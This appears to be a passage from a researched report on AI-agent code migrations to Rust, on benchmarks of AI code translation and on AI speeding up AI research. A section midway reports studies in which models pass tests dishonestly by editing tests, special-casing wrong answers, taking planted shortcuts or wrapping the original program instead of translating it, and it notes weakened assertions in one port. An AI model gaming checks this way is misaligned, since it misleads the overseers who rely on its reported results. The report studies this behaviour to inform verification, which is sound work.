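In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, disputes much of this account. He had fallen out with Bun's team, and much of the post is about that. Sumner, for his part, works for Anthropic, which sells Claude. Kelley's technical objections can still be judged on their merits.

Kelley asks how a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code can be good enough for a million lines that nobody has reviewed. This is a fair challenge, and the 19 regressions support it. But Bun's old memory bugs often appeared only when events happened in an unusual order, which tests rarely reproduce, while a mistranslated function more often fails in ordinary use, where Bun has many tests. Sumner also used AI reviewers and read many of the files alongside the Zig originals, though nobody could have read a million lines closely in 11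 days.

Kelley is largely right about the size of the program. On Windows, Bun shrank from 94 to 76 megabytes, but by Sumner's figures the initial port saved only 3.8 of those 18 megabytes. On Linux it saved 6.8 of 18. The rest came from work such as merging identical functions and removing unused data, which Kelley argues the team could have done in Zig. Sumner doesn't claim otherwise, but he presents the whole reduction under the heading "Bun is better in Rust".

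Sumner attributes the speed gain to an optimisation that treats the Rust and C++ parts as one program at build time. Kelley replies that Zig had supported this kind of optimisation for as long as Bun had existed. AkitaOnRails, a programmer who supports the rewrite, used two AI models to work out the best case against it in *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), which takes a middle position. The port changed the language, build settings and code organisation together, so nobody can attribute the gain to any one of them.

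Kelley thinks more generally that teams get rid of bugs by putting in the time, whatever the language. AkitaOnRails concedes that stricter rules and better tools might have fixed many of Bun's bugs while keeping it in Zig, but points out that this would also have been a rewrite. Nobody knows whether it would have been cheaper than the one in Rust.

The two sides also argued about fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs. Sumner wrote that Bun did this around the clock. Kelley recalled the team saying in calls that it did none, and an earlier version of the post called Sumner's statement "an outright fabrication". Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, found that Bun had added a fuzzing tool in November 2025, around the time the calls stopped, so Sumner and Kelley may both be right. After the port, Bun began fuzzing all its parsers, and 100 billion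 runs led to about 15 fixes.

*Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, by Piirainen, criticizes the rewrite from a user's perspective. Sumner had announced the stable version for 7 July and then postponed it repeatedly. Bun had over 5,000 proposed changes waiting, and in one month an automated account made about 15,800 changes while Sumner made 790. The queue suggests that agents were proposing changes faster than the team could decide what to do with them, although a long queue is not a fault in the program.

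### GitHub's Copilot runtime

In September 2026, Toub described the port of Copilot's runtime, which manages sessions, runs tools and sends requests to the language model. GitHub had written the runtime in TypeScript, and the Rust version has more than 800,000 lines.

Sumner had replaced Bun's code all at once because he thought a gradual rewrite would fill up with temporary code. GitHub rewrote its Copilot runtime one part at a time. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the port took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, while GitHub kept releasing new versions. The old and new code worked together through N-API, an interface that lets a JavaScript program call compiled code. An engineer could rewrite one part of the runtime in Rust, and the remaining TypeScript would call it as before.

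Suppose the runtime has a part that reads files for the agent. After the team ports that part to Rust, a TypeScript function still receives each request, but it passes the request to Rust and returns the answer. Once the code that calls this function is also in Rust, it can call the file-reading code directly, and the team can delete the TypeScript function.

This makes faults easier to find, because a new problem probably comes from one of the latest parts. However, it requires temporary code, and the program spends time converting values between languages. Anthropic found these drawbacks too great when it moved only its parser to Rust. GitHub accepted them for a few months while working towards a full port, which is a better reason to put up with them.

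GitHub checked the parts with automated tests and human review, but the average pull request had more than 6,000 lines of Rust. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading all 800,000 lines would take 2,000 hours, or about a working year. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, states that no human read all of the code. As with Bun, people had to choose which code to review and relied on the tests for the rest.

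Jovanović puts the cost at roughly $120,000 in tokens, or 15 cents per line of Rust. Bun's port cost about 21 cents per line, based on the 780,000 lines it had in July. The figures are close for such different projects, but neither includes salaries. GitHub advertised its port as the work of one engineer with a team of agents. Jovanović says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect other programs to the runtime.

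*Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub's estimate that a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents. Downie had moved a blogging program of about 40,000 lines to a newer framework by hand, starting in 2017. Old web addresses, passwords and designs had to keep working. A line count doesn't reflect these requirements, yet one forgotten address format can break thousands of links.

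In GitHub's benchmarks, the Rust runtime was 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one when it ran as a separate program, and 6 to 21 times as fast when an application loaded it directly. The second mode avoids sending messages between two programs, but a crash in the runtime can also crash the application. GitHub left that mode off by default. As with the Messages API, the time spent waiting for the model stays the same.

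*Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) reports that Microsoft, like Anthropic, moved a service from Python to Rust while customers were using it. The service, Copilot Cowork, carries out office tasks, and the team rewrote its runtime. Agents wrote most of the service's code. On 21 October, nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests, or about one per engineer every three and a half minutes over an eight-hour day. Automated checks and AI reviewers examined every change, and people concentrated on the risky ones.

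### A browser engine with identical output

A smaller port used a stricter standard. The developer of Ladybird, a new web browser, used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to move part of its JavaScript engine to Rust. That part turns JavaScript into simple instructions for the engine to carry out, and the old and new versions had to produce byte-for-byte identical instructions. Willison quotes the developer's account from February 2026.

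The port was about 25,000 lines and took two weeks, but the developer would have expected it to take several months by hand. The developer chose what to port and in what order, and guided the agents with hundreds of short prompts. At that rate, 800,000 lines would take more than a year, so this way of working doesn't scale to Bun or Copilot unless the agents get more freedom.

Exact comparison was easy for Ladybird because the same JavaScript should always produce the same instructions. Ladybird could also run the old and new code on any file, with no customer data to protect. It could therefore apply the same standard as Anthropic's comparison of prompts without building a system like Anthropic's for live traffic.

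### LiteLLM's route-by-route port

LiteLLM's port to Rust is the most cautious of these projects. The company doesn't attribute the code to AI agents, so this section includes the port for its contrasting method rather than as another example of what agents can do.

LiteLLM (2026) planned to move one kind of request at a time, starting with text recognition in scanned documents, which has few options and no streamed replies. The Rust code's output had to match the Python code's before it could handle these requests for a given model provider. The team would then extend it to other providers before starting on the next kind of request.

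According to LiteLLM's *[Beta] Rust AI Gateway*, the optional Rust core was off by default. When switched on, it accepted only plain text chat requests whose replies arrived all at once. Switching it on would have made no difference to the travel firm in the Oslo example, because the firm's requests include a weather tool.

The program made this choice before it contacted the model provider. If something went wrong after the provider received the request, the customer got an error. Retrying the request through Python might have worked, but the customer would have paid for two replies.

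Falling back to Python protects customers when Rust can't handle a request, but not when Rust makes a silent mistake, such as changing a degree sign. Only the earlier comparison of outputs could have caught mistakes like that. The team also has to maintain both versions while both are in use, and the new version receives the difficult requests last, even though the team would learn the most about it from them.

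LiteLLM planned to move text recognition to Rust by 15 August and chat by 1 September, and to have a complete Rust server by 1 December. A later notice in the documentation lists only two kinds of request on Rust, which are text recognition for every provider and speech transcription for Amazon's Bedrock service. Both now always use Rust, while chat is back on Python and the customer's switch has no effect. If this is still true in December, LiteLLM will be well behind its plan. The method is meant to keep customers from noticing the changes, and they have probably noticed very little.

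In LiteLLM's benchmark, the Rust gateway handled 6,782 requests per second against 453 for Python, used 32 megabytes of memory instead of 359, and added 0.05 milliseconds to each request instead of 7.5. The test used a simulated provider and covered only the code that forwards requests. With a real model that takes two seconds to answer, a customer would get the reply only about 0.4% sooner, so the main benefit is needing fewer machines.

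### Anthropic's advice on when to migrate

In July 2026, Anthropic published a guide to large migrations, based on ten that its developers had carried out within a month. It puts the traditional cost of moving a million lines of code at $3 to $4 million over four years, and the new cost at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

The size of the saving depends heavily on the baseline. Bun's $165,000 is about a twentieth of $3 to $4 million, but a third of what Sumner's three engineers would have cost for a year. Both baselines are estimates for work nobody did. Sumner's is more convincing because it is for a particular program he knows well.

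The guide's second example is an internal tool that Mike Krieger, who co-leads a group at Anthropic, moved from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Krieger let the agents port the whole program, improved their instructions, threw the code away and started again. He kept the third attempt.

The main part used 27 million tokens. Even at $50 per million, the highest price inferred for Bun, they would have cost only $1,350. The count may leave out cached input, but the port was evidently far cheaper than Bun's.

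Krieger had no large test suite that could run on both versions, so Claude wrote a script that ran the old and new programs on seven realistic tasks and compared the results. Claude then designed more tests and ran them for four nights, fixing what failed. Before the port, building the tool for all platforms took 30 minutes per release; a build now takes about two seconds.

In its guide, Anthropic advises teams to migrate when they have a definite problem, and thinks a year of memory bugs or one persistent bottleneck can now be enough reason. Teams first need a "judge", a set of checks that works on both the old and new versions. If Claude rewrites tests, Anthropic recommends having other agents look for weakened assertions. It also recommends running the judge on deliberately broken code to confirm that the checks fail (a form of mutation testing).

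Gergely adds two conditions that the Bun port met: a highly motivated engineer who knows the program well, and a very strong test suite. These seem harder to get than the money for tokens. A company whose experts have left and whose program has few tests may be unable to tell whether the result is right, however many tokens it buys.

The guide understates the risk. It describes the worst case as deleting the new code and trying again, which is true until the new version goes into service. After that, a fault can reach customers and damage their data, and the old version may be hard to restore.

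### The projects side by side

| Project | Source of truth | Method of checking | Time from first draft to production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | The Zig code and its tests | 60,000 reusable tests, AI reviewers, some human reading | 6 weeks to Claude Code, 15 weeks to the stable release |
| Copilot runtime | The TypeScript version | Automated tests and human review, part by part | No single interval, as parts moved over 14.5 weeks |
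| Krieger's internal tool | The Python version | Seven tasks on both versions, then tests written by Claude | Not published, though the port took a weekend |
| LiteLLM | The Python version | Matching output for each provider and kind of request | Different for each kind of request, and unfinished |
| Messages API | The running Python service | Ported tests, comparison on live requests, engineers' review | About 5 months |

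Bun reached its first large group of users about three times as fast as the Messages API. Bun's ready-made tests are a likely reason, but Claude Code was also an easier first customer because Anthropic controls both Bun and Claude Code and could have restored the old Bun in the next update. The final column also reflects how much risk each company would accept, so it doesn't measure how well the agents worked.

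### The ports that nobody wrote about

All of the finished ports in the table succeeded, but this is not good evidence that such ports usually succeed, because companies choose which projects to describe. Anthropic and GitHub also sell coding agents, so they have a commercial reason to publicize successes rather than failures.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let *s* be the share of ports that succeed, *a* the chance that a company publishes a success and *b* the chance that it publishes a failure. The share of successes among published ports is then

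*s* × *a* / (*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*)

Suppose companies publish accounts of half their successful ports and one in a hundred of their failed ones. Successes would then make up about 93% of published accounts if only 20% of ports succeed, and 99.8% if 90% succeed. The chance that five published accounts would all be successes is about 68% in the first case and 99% in the second, so a reader who sees only the five accounts can hardly tell a method that usually fails from one that nearly always works.

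Failed rewrites are more likely to go unreported when an attempt takes only a weekend, because the team has less to explain than one that gave up after two years. Anthropic's guide reports ten migrations in a month but not how many its developers started.

The published programs are also unusual. Bun's creator worked on its port, with early access to a new model and tens of thousands of tests. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* discusses a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", which Bun's port nominally beat. But the paper is concerned with the old systems of governments and banks, whose managers would like to believe such a promise, and it calls the idea dangerously naive for programs of several million lines. Bun's success is weak evidence that agents could rewrite a payment system that nobody fully understands any more.

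Calculating a failure rate would require a list of ports made before anyone knew how they would turn out. LiteLLM came closest to this by publishing its dates in June, so outsiders can see that its plan changed. If Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft announced their next ten ports in the same way, with the tests they planned to use and the faults they would count, outsiders would learn more from even a few abandoned ports than from another success.

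## Controlled experiments on AI code translation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers test several AI models under the same conditions. The researchers choose the tasks before anyone knows which ones the models can complete, and they count the failures, so benchmarks are the closest available substitute for a list of both successful and failed ports.

Researchers need hundreds of translation attempts, so they have to keep each one cheap. In a typical attempt, one agent works without human help on a program that has no users.

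### From small C programs to large ones

*CRUST-Bench* (Khatry, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on translating 100 C programs, averaging 958 lines, into safe Rust, meaning Rust without "unsafe" blocks. The researchers wrote an outline of each Rust program's functions and data types, and adapted the C tests to it. A translation was correct if it followed the outline, compiled and passed every test. The best model, OpenAI's o1, translated 15 of the 100 programs correctly at the first attempt. With three rounds of repairs, the strongest models translated 32 to 37% correctly.

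Ten months later, *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 21 programs of up to 211,000 lines, 11 of which had to be rewritten in Rust. All the programs run from the command line or answer web requests, so the same tests worked on the old and new versions. The agents never saw these tests. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 did best, passing 48% of the tests on average. Across all four agents, the pass rate was 91% for programs under 10,000 lines, 67% for medium-sized ones and 15% for those over 50,000 lines.

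Some of these failures were less serious than they look. One agent translated a line-counting tool almost completely, but its counts were off by one, so it failed 96% of the tests. On large programs, agents tended to stop early. One wrote 1,059 lines of Rust to replace a program of 122,000 lines. The agents had four hours per program, but even Claude Code, the slowest, took only 39 minutes on average. The 15% therefore partly reflects how early the agents stopped.

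Other faults came from libraries that look equivalent but behave differently. Some search patterns that work in Go fail silently in Rust or match the wrong text. The emoji bug in the Messages API had a similar cause.

Only one of the 21 tasks was a translation from Python to Rust. The program was HTTPie, a 19,200-line tool for sending web requests. Claude Code passed 96% of the tests, another agent using the same Claude model passed 45%, and the two agents using GPT-5.2 passed none. One program is not enough to judge how well agents translate Python to Rust, especially since a similar Rust tool already existed and the models may have been trained on its code.

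### The last one per cent

The experiment closest to Anthropic's port is *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents 6 to 30 hours to move each of 20 open-source programs to a new technology. Seven of the tasks were rewrites in another language. As in Anthropic's live comparison, the old program's output was the standard for correctness. The researchers recorded that output and turned it into 130,118 checks.

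Each attempt had to get through three stages. First, a model read the code to confirm that the new technology had replaced the old one. The new program then had to pass every check. Finally, six other agents had an hour each to find a case in which the two versions behaved differently.

| Attempts that | Language rewrites | All migrations |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 182 | 520 |
| Really replaced the old technology | 100 | 340 |
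| Also passed every check | 12 | 88 |
| Also survived the six agents | 4 | 28 |

Only 2% of the language rewrites succeeded. Claude Opus 5 was the best model overall, and at its best setting it succeeded on 5 of the 20 tasks.

Of the 340 attempts that completed the migration, 58% passed at least 99% of the checks, but only 26% passed them all. Eighteen attempts, spread over more than one program, failed only one check. In one web application, the fault slightly changed the address of the start page, which would have broken users' bookmarks. Under the standard of passing every check, the Rust version of the Messages API would have scored zero in April, when it passed 98% of its tests.

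The third stage is the best controlled evidence that passing a large test suite doesn't show that a translation behaves the same as the original. The six agents found a difference in 60 of the 88 programs that had passed every check, typically within 17 minutes. One of the programs was ChartMuseum, a server that accepts uploaded files. The old version cut off a line of each request at the first space or semicolon, while the new one cut it off only at a semicolon. An extra space could therefore send an upload to the wrong part of the program. The researchers hadn't known about this behaviour when they wrote the checks.

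The first stage is stricter than a company might want. Five Rust versions of cmark, a program that converts formatted text, passed every check but failed this stage because they copied the C code statement by statement, including its manual memory management. Bun's first Rust version was also a literal translation and might have failed for a similar reason.

Trying again helps less than the overall success rate suggests. Each task had 26 attempts. If every attempt had the same 5.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success per task would be

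1 − (1 − 0.054)²⁶ ≈ 76%

About 15 of the 20 tasks should then have had at least one success, but only seven did. Some programs were evidently much harder for all the models, so a company can't assume that enough attempts will produce a correct port.

### Faster if correct

*FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured speed as well as correctness. In 30 tasks, agents had to translate code into Rust or Go, starting from Python in 20 of them. In another 30, they had to speed up code without changing its language.

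| | Rewrite in Rust or Go | Same language |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the old behaviour | 57% | 87% |
| Measurably faster, if correct | 76% | 21% |
| Both | 43% | 18% |

This supports Anthropic's decision to change languages instead of looking for more savings within Python. It is also consistent with the company's experience that improving speed was easier than matching the old behaviour. But half the programs had 420 lines or fewer, and the researchers kept only tasks in which the code to be improved took up at least half the running time. The gains would be smaller in a program that mostly waits for something else.

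### What a larger budget changes

In two benchmarks from 2026, the agent can run the old program and read its documentation but can't see its code, which makes the task harder in one way than a port.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on rebuilding 200 programs, and none of them rebuilt any program completely. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the hidden tests on only 3% of the programs. The same model scored 56% on MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research organisation Epoch AI, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

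The tasks differ, since ProgramBench includes some enormous programs and MirrorCode gives agents sample tests, but effort probably also explains part of the gap. On ProgramBench, Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program and stopped well before the step limit. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a single attempt that ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. In another, Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists, which Epoch AI estimates would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of this toolkit passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, one short of the perfect score the benchmark requires.

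Scores also go out of date quickly. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes an estimate by the benchmark's developers that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. The 15% from *CRUST-Bench* is therefore very weak evidence of what Claude could do during the port.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Researchers have also tested whether models will satisfy a check by dishonest means. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed the tests of existing programming problems so that they contradicted the written instructions. A simple case might look like this:

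```
INVENTED IMPOSSIBLE TASK
Instructions:  convert a temperature from °C to °F
Test 1:        0 °C gives 32 °F
Test 2:        10 °C gives 51 °F   (the right answer is 50)
```

No correct program can pass the second test. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so they counted every pass as cheating. A model could pass by editing the test, for instance, or by writing code that gives the wrong answer in just this case.

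OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks based on real software projects when one expected value was wrong, but on only 3% of the short programming puzzles. The rates also depended heavily on the setup. In these comparisons, the tests contradicted each other as well:

| Change to the setup | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, on puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
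| Stricter instructions, on puzzles | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| An option to stop and alert a person, on software projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and alert a person, on software projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly ended successful cheating in all models, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable problems. Letting models read the tests but not change them avoided most of that loss. This worked well against Claude models, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but models could still cheat in other ways.

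Anthropic couldn't lock the Messages API's tests in this way while Claude was porting them. The 100 or so weakened assertions are what one would expect from the experiment, although some may have been honest mistakes. But the cheating rates can't predict how many tests an agent will weaken in a port, because the experiment left no honest way to pass, while correct Rust code could pass most of the ported tests.

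Later experiments suggest that better instructions don't always solve the problem. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measured how often agents took optional shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks. Rates ranged from 21% for Kimi K2.5 to 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a prompt that stressed valid results lowered them by only about six percentage points. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that cheating on five benchmarks generally increased with each model release until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which reversed the trend.

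In translation tasks, an agent can take a shortcut by keeping the old program and wrapping it in a thin layer of new code. In an early trial by Li and colleagues with ten programs, OpenAI's agent Codex passed 99.5% of the tests, but for five of the programs its "translation" just ran the original. The agents stopped once the instructions prohibited this and threatened a score of zero. Anthropic can rule out this shortcut for most of the request path from its measurements alone, because a Rust program that still ran all the old Python code wouldn't have used 70% less processor time.

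*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' results on two sets of tests. The agents could see the tests that tried each feature on its own, but not those that combined several features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but pass rates were lower on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of cheating. That seems too harsh, because an agent can overlook how two features interact without cheating. Either way, the code is less reliable than its visible test results suggest.

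Anthropic's live comparison was much like a hidden test set, because the agents couldn't tailor the code to requests they never saw. The code passed 98% of tests but matched on a quarter of prompts in the live comparison. That drop has other causes too, but it fits the pattern in these experiments.

### From benchmark to live service

In some respects, the Messages API was harder to port than a benchmark program. Anthropic kept adding features to the Python service during the port, whereas a benchmark program doesn't change. Most benchmark checks send an input and look at the output, so they rarely test timing or heavy traffic. Benchmark programs are also usually open source, so a model may remember parts of them. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized, but it can't rule out that memory helped.

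The port was easier in other respects, because Claude had months instead of hours, engineers who reviewed its work, and a steady supply of newly found differences. Such feedback can help a lot. In a trial by Li and colleagues, Claude Code returned to its own translations four times without seeing the hidden tests. Its translation of the line-counting tool went from passing 8% of those tests to 96%, but that of a large task manager improved only from 20% to 21%, because most of its features were still missing. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, telling GPT-6 Astra how fast its code ran raised its success rate from 16% to 40% over three rounds.

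The low success rates in these benchmarks are therefore poor estimates of how often a company's port will fail. They measure what an agent delivers by itself, which in Anthropic's case would be closer to the first week's draft than to the service customers received in September. Both the experiments and the case reports show that an agent alone can quickly produce a nearly correct program, but that the remaining faults are hard to find and passing the tests doesn't rule them out.

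Agents did badly on most benchmark programs above 50,000 lines, yet companies have used them to port much larger ones. Bun had over 500,000 lines and GitHub's Copilot runtime over 800,000. Newer models and human guidance probably explain some of this difference, and companies are more likely to publish their successes. Bun's port also cost far more per line than the benchmark runs, at about 31 cents per line of Zig. In Hong and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 5 at its best setting cost about $75 per task. That would be 1.7 cents per line of the old program even for the smallest language rewrite, which had 4,400 lines.

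Researchers could measure how much the budget matters by having agents port the same large program with $75 and with $165,000. But Hong and colleagues made 26 attempts at each task, and that many attempts at $165,000 each would cost about $4.3 million for a single program.

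## What the rewrite says about AI speeding up AI companies

Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. If this helps the company build the next Claude sooner, and the next Claude helps even more, AI could improve much faster than it has so far. The size of the effect depends on how much faster a company works once AI does its coding. The Messages API rewrite is useful evidence because Anthropic has published roughly how long both the writing and the checking took.

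### Claude's share of the code

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits in February 2025, when the company launched Claude Code.

Claude's share of the code isn't enough to calculate a speed-up. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If Claude now writes 80 of those lines, the engineer saves some time but produces no more code. If the engineer still writes 100 lines and Claude adds 400, output is five times as high. Claude's share is 80% in both cases. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* makes the same objection, though it acknowledges that the share has some predictive value and is easy to measure.

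The amount of code is more informative, though it is also a poor measure of progress. *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers ship on average eight times as much code as in earlier years. But Bun's port produced 780,000 lines of Rust for a program that did much the same as before.

Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. People judge this badly, though. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The models have improved a lot since then, but that doesn't make people better at estimating their own speed.

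### Six agent hours for every employee hour

In October 2026, Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, in which Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's workforce using employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, surveys, calendars and 17 interviews. They found that by August, agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to 1, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary.

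The ratio depends on how the researchers counted. They included only sessions that an employee had started and was directing. They counted the time an agent spent running the model or using tools as work, but not waits of more than 30 minutes. If an agent started helpers, the researchers counted the helpers' hours too. They assumed each employee worked 40 hours a week.

An engineer whose agent runs five helpers for an hour can therefore add six agent hours to the total, even if five of the six agents look for a bug in the wrong place. Those hours aren't equivalent to six hours of an engineer's work. The count also leaves out agents that run without an employee directing them, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, so it may miss many of the agents that a coordinating Claude assigned during the port.

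Engineers also made 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) per person as in December 2025. Anthropic had tripled in size within a year, and much else had changed, so the researchers also compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. Engineers counted as adopters from the first month in which they had at least five agent sessions.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, adopters go from 1,000 to 3,000 added lines a month, while the others go from 1,000 to 1,500 over the same period. The estimated effect of agents would be the difference between the two increases, or 1,500 lines a month. Subtracting one increase from the other removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a company-wide deadline.

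Wilmers and colleagues found a large increase after engineers adopted agents, but they acknowledge that the timing of adoption wasn't random. An engineer who starts using agents on the first day of a big new project would have written more code that month anyway.

They also checked whether the extra code was worse by comparing code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the program. Engineers deleted or undid both kinds equally often. This fairly careful comparison counts against the idea that agents mostly produce code that somebody soon has to throw away. However, it can't detect faults that nobody notices, such as a missing sentence in a prompt, and engineers may have kept the hardest code for themselves.

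### Agents waiting for people

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of the time in employees' Claude sessions waiting for a person. Doubling the agent's speed would shorten such a session by only 10%, while having a person always answer immediately would shorten it by 80%.

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what agents can deliver. They estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write, at 250 words a minute. For engineering and research, reading a week of output would take 424 hours, or more than ten working weeks. That implies an output of about 8.5 million tokens a week.

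During the port, a program grouped millions of possible mismatches by fingerprint so that nobody had to read them all, and engineers looked at proposed fixes. Building and supervising such systems ("meta-work" in the study) rose from 10% to 22% of employees' Claude sessions. The median time employees spend in meetings also rose 20% in a year.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This gap is important because a waiting agent costs little, and an engineer with ten agents may get the most done by letting nine of them wait. The 80% figure shows that people are the scarce resource in these sessions, but it doesn't show how much useful work Anthropic loses as a result.

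Hochstein also highlights an engineer's complaint that agents ask for help as urgently with trivial problems as with serious ones. Engineers' attention is therefore scarce partly because agents use it badly, which better agents or tools could fix.

### How much faster was the port?

Claude wrote the first version in about a week, and checking it took about 22 weeks, from April to September. If Claude had written the first version instantly, Anthropic would have saved one week out of about 23, or about 4%.

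This makes further gains in coding speed look almost worthless, but it leaves out what the project would have taken without AI. Let *W* be the weeks that people would have needed to write the code and *C* the weeks they would have needed to check it. Then

speed-up = (*W* + *C*) / (1 + 22)

Anthropic hasn't published *W*, so any value is an assumption. If people had needed 52 weeks to write the code and the same 22 to check it, the project would have taken 74 weeks, and Claude made it about 3.2 times as fast. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

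| Weeks for people to write | Weeks for people to check | Total without AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 22 | 48 | 2.1 times |
| 52 | 22 | 74 | 3.2 times |
| 104 | 22 | 126 | 5.5 times |
| 52 | 44 | 96 | 4.2 times |

The last row is there because agents did much of the checking, so people alone would probably have needed more than 22 weeks. But programmers who spent a year writing the code might have made fewer mistakes than Claude made in a week, leaving less to check.

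So the port could have been several times faster than a human project, even though faster coding would hardly have shortened it further. Speeding up one step helps less as that step shrinks compared with the others, a rule engineers call Amdahl's law. Anthropic would now gain far more by halving the checking, which would cut the project from 23 weeks to 12.

These figures measure calendar time. Nobody can do the same calculation for labour because the cost figures are missing. It's also doubtful that Claude saved Anthropic a year, because in 2024 the company had refused to do the rewrite by hand. If it didn't, the benefit is a cheaper and somewhat faster service that Anthropic might otherwise have gone without, which could be worth more or less than a year's work.

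### From more code to faster research

Researchers have tried to work out what eight times as much code means for Anthropic's research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumes that research staff used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with that half. In a standard economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, the increase in a researcher's output is then

*U* = *M*^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

where *M* is the increase in code and β is the share of time that went into coding. Output rises by less than eight times because researchers also need ideas, discussions and decisions, and these haven't multiplied.

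We can also use Kwa's argument to test the claim that checking strictly limits everything else. Suppose every hour of coding required an hour of other work that AI couldn't speed up. Even if coding took no time, researchers could at most double their output, code included, by spending the whole day on the other work instead of half. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code, so either each line now needs less human work, or much of the new code is worth less than the old.

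Some of it probably is worth less. AI tends to use more lines for the same job, and people ask it for things they would never have bothered to write themselves. Kwa adjusts for some of this:

| Assumption about the extra code | Increase in a researcher's output |
|---|---|
| As useful per line as the old code | 2.8 times |
| AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code | 2.3 to 2.7 times |
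| The same, and AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.8 to 2.1 times |

Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with the model. One weak point is its assumption that researchers divide their time sensibly. If they find coding with Claude more fun, they may produce more code than their research needs.

A company's progress also depends on computing power, because researchers need it to run experiments. Kwa cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress grows with labour to the power of 0.55 and computing power to the power of 0.45. If the company's chips stayed the same, making its researchers 2.8 times as productive would make its progress only about 1.8 times as fast. Its researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double its speed.

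METR later tried to measure Anthropic's progress more directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 people. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

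The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gives 1.4 times.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, so if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. This guess is the least certain part of the assessment, and outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR saw that evidence, took no payment from Anthropic and still estimated a pace near two, so its conclusion deserves more weight than the public numbers alone would justify.

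### Does checking set the pace?

Smith (2026), in *Anthropic’s Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives*, argues that generating code is becoming easier than proving that it works, and that companies should invest in verification. Wolff made a similar point about Claude Code in a 2025 conference talk, *Engineering at AI Speed*, arguing that feedback matters more than the speed of implementation. If they are right, each further gain in coding will speed up a company only a little until its verification improves, though neither forecasts how fast AI will progress.

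Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) METR's central estimate is well above that range, although its lowest alternative estimate, 1.1, is below it.

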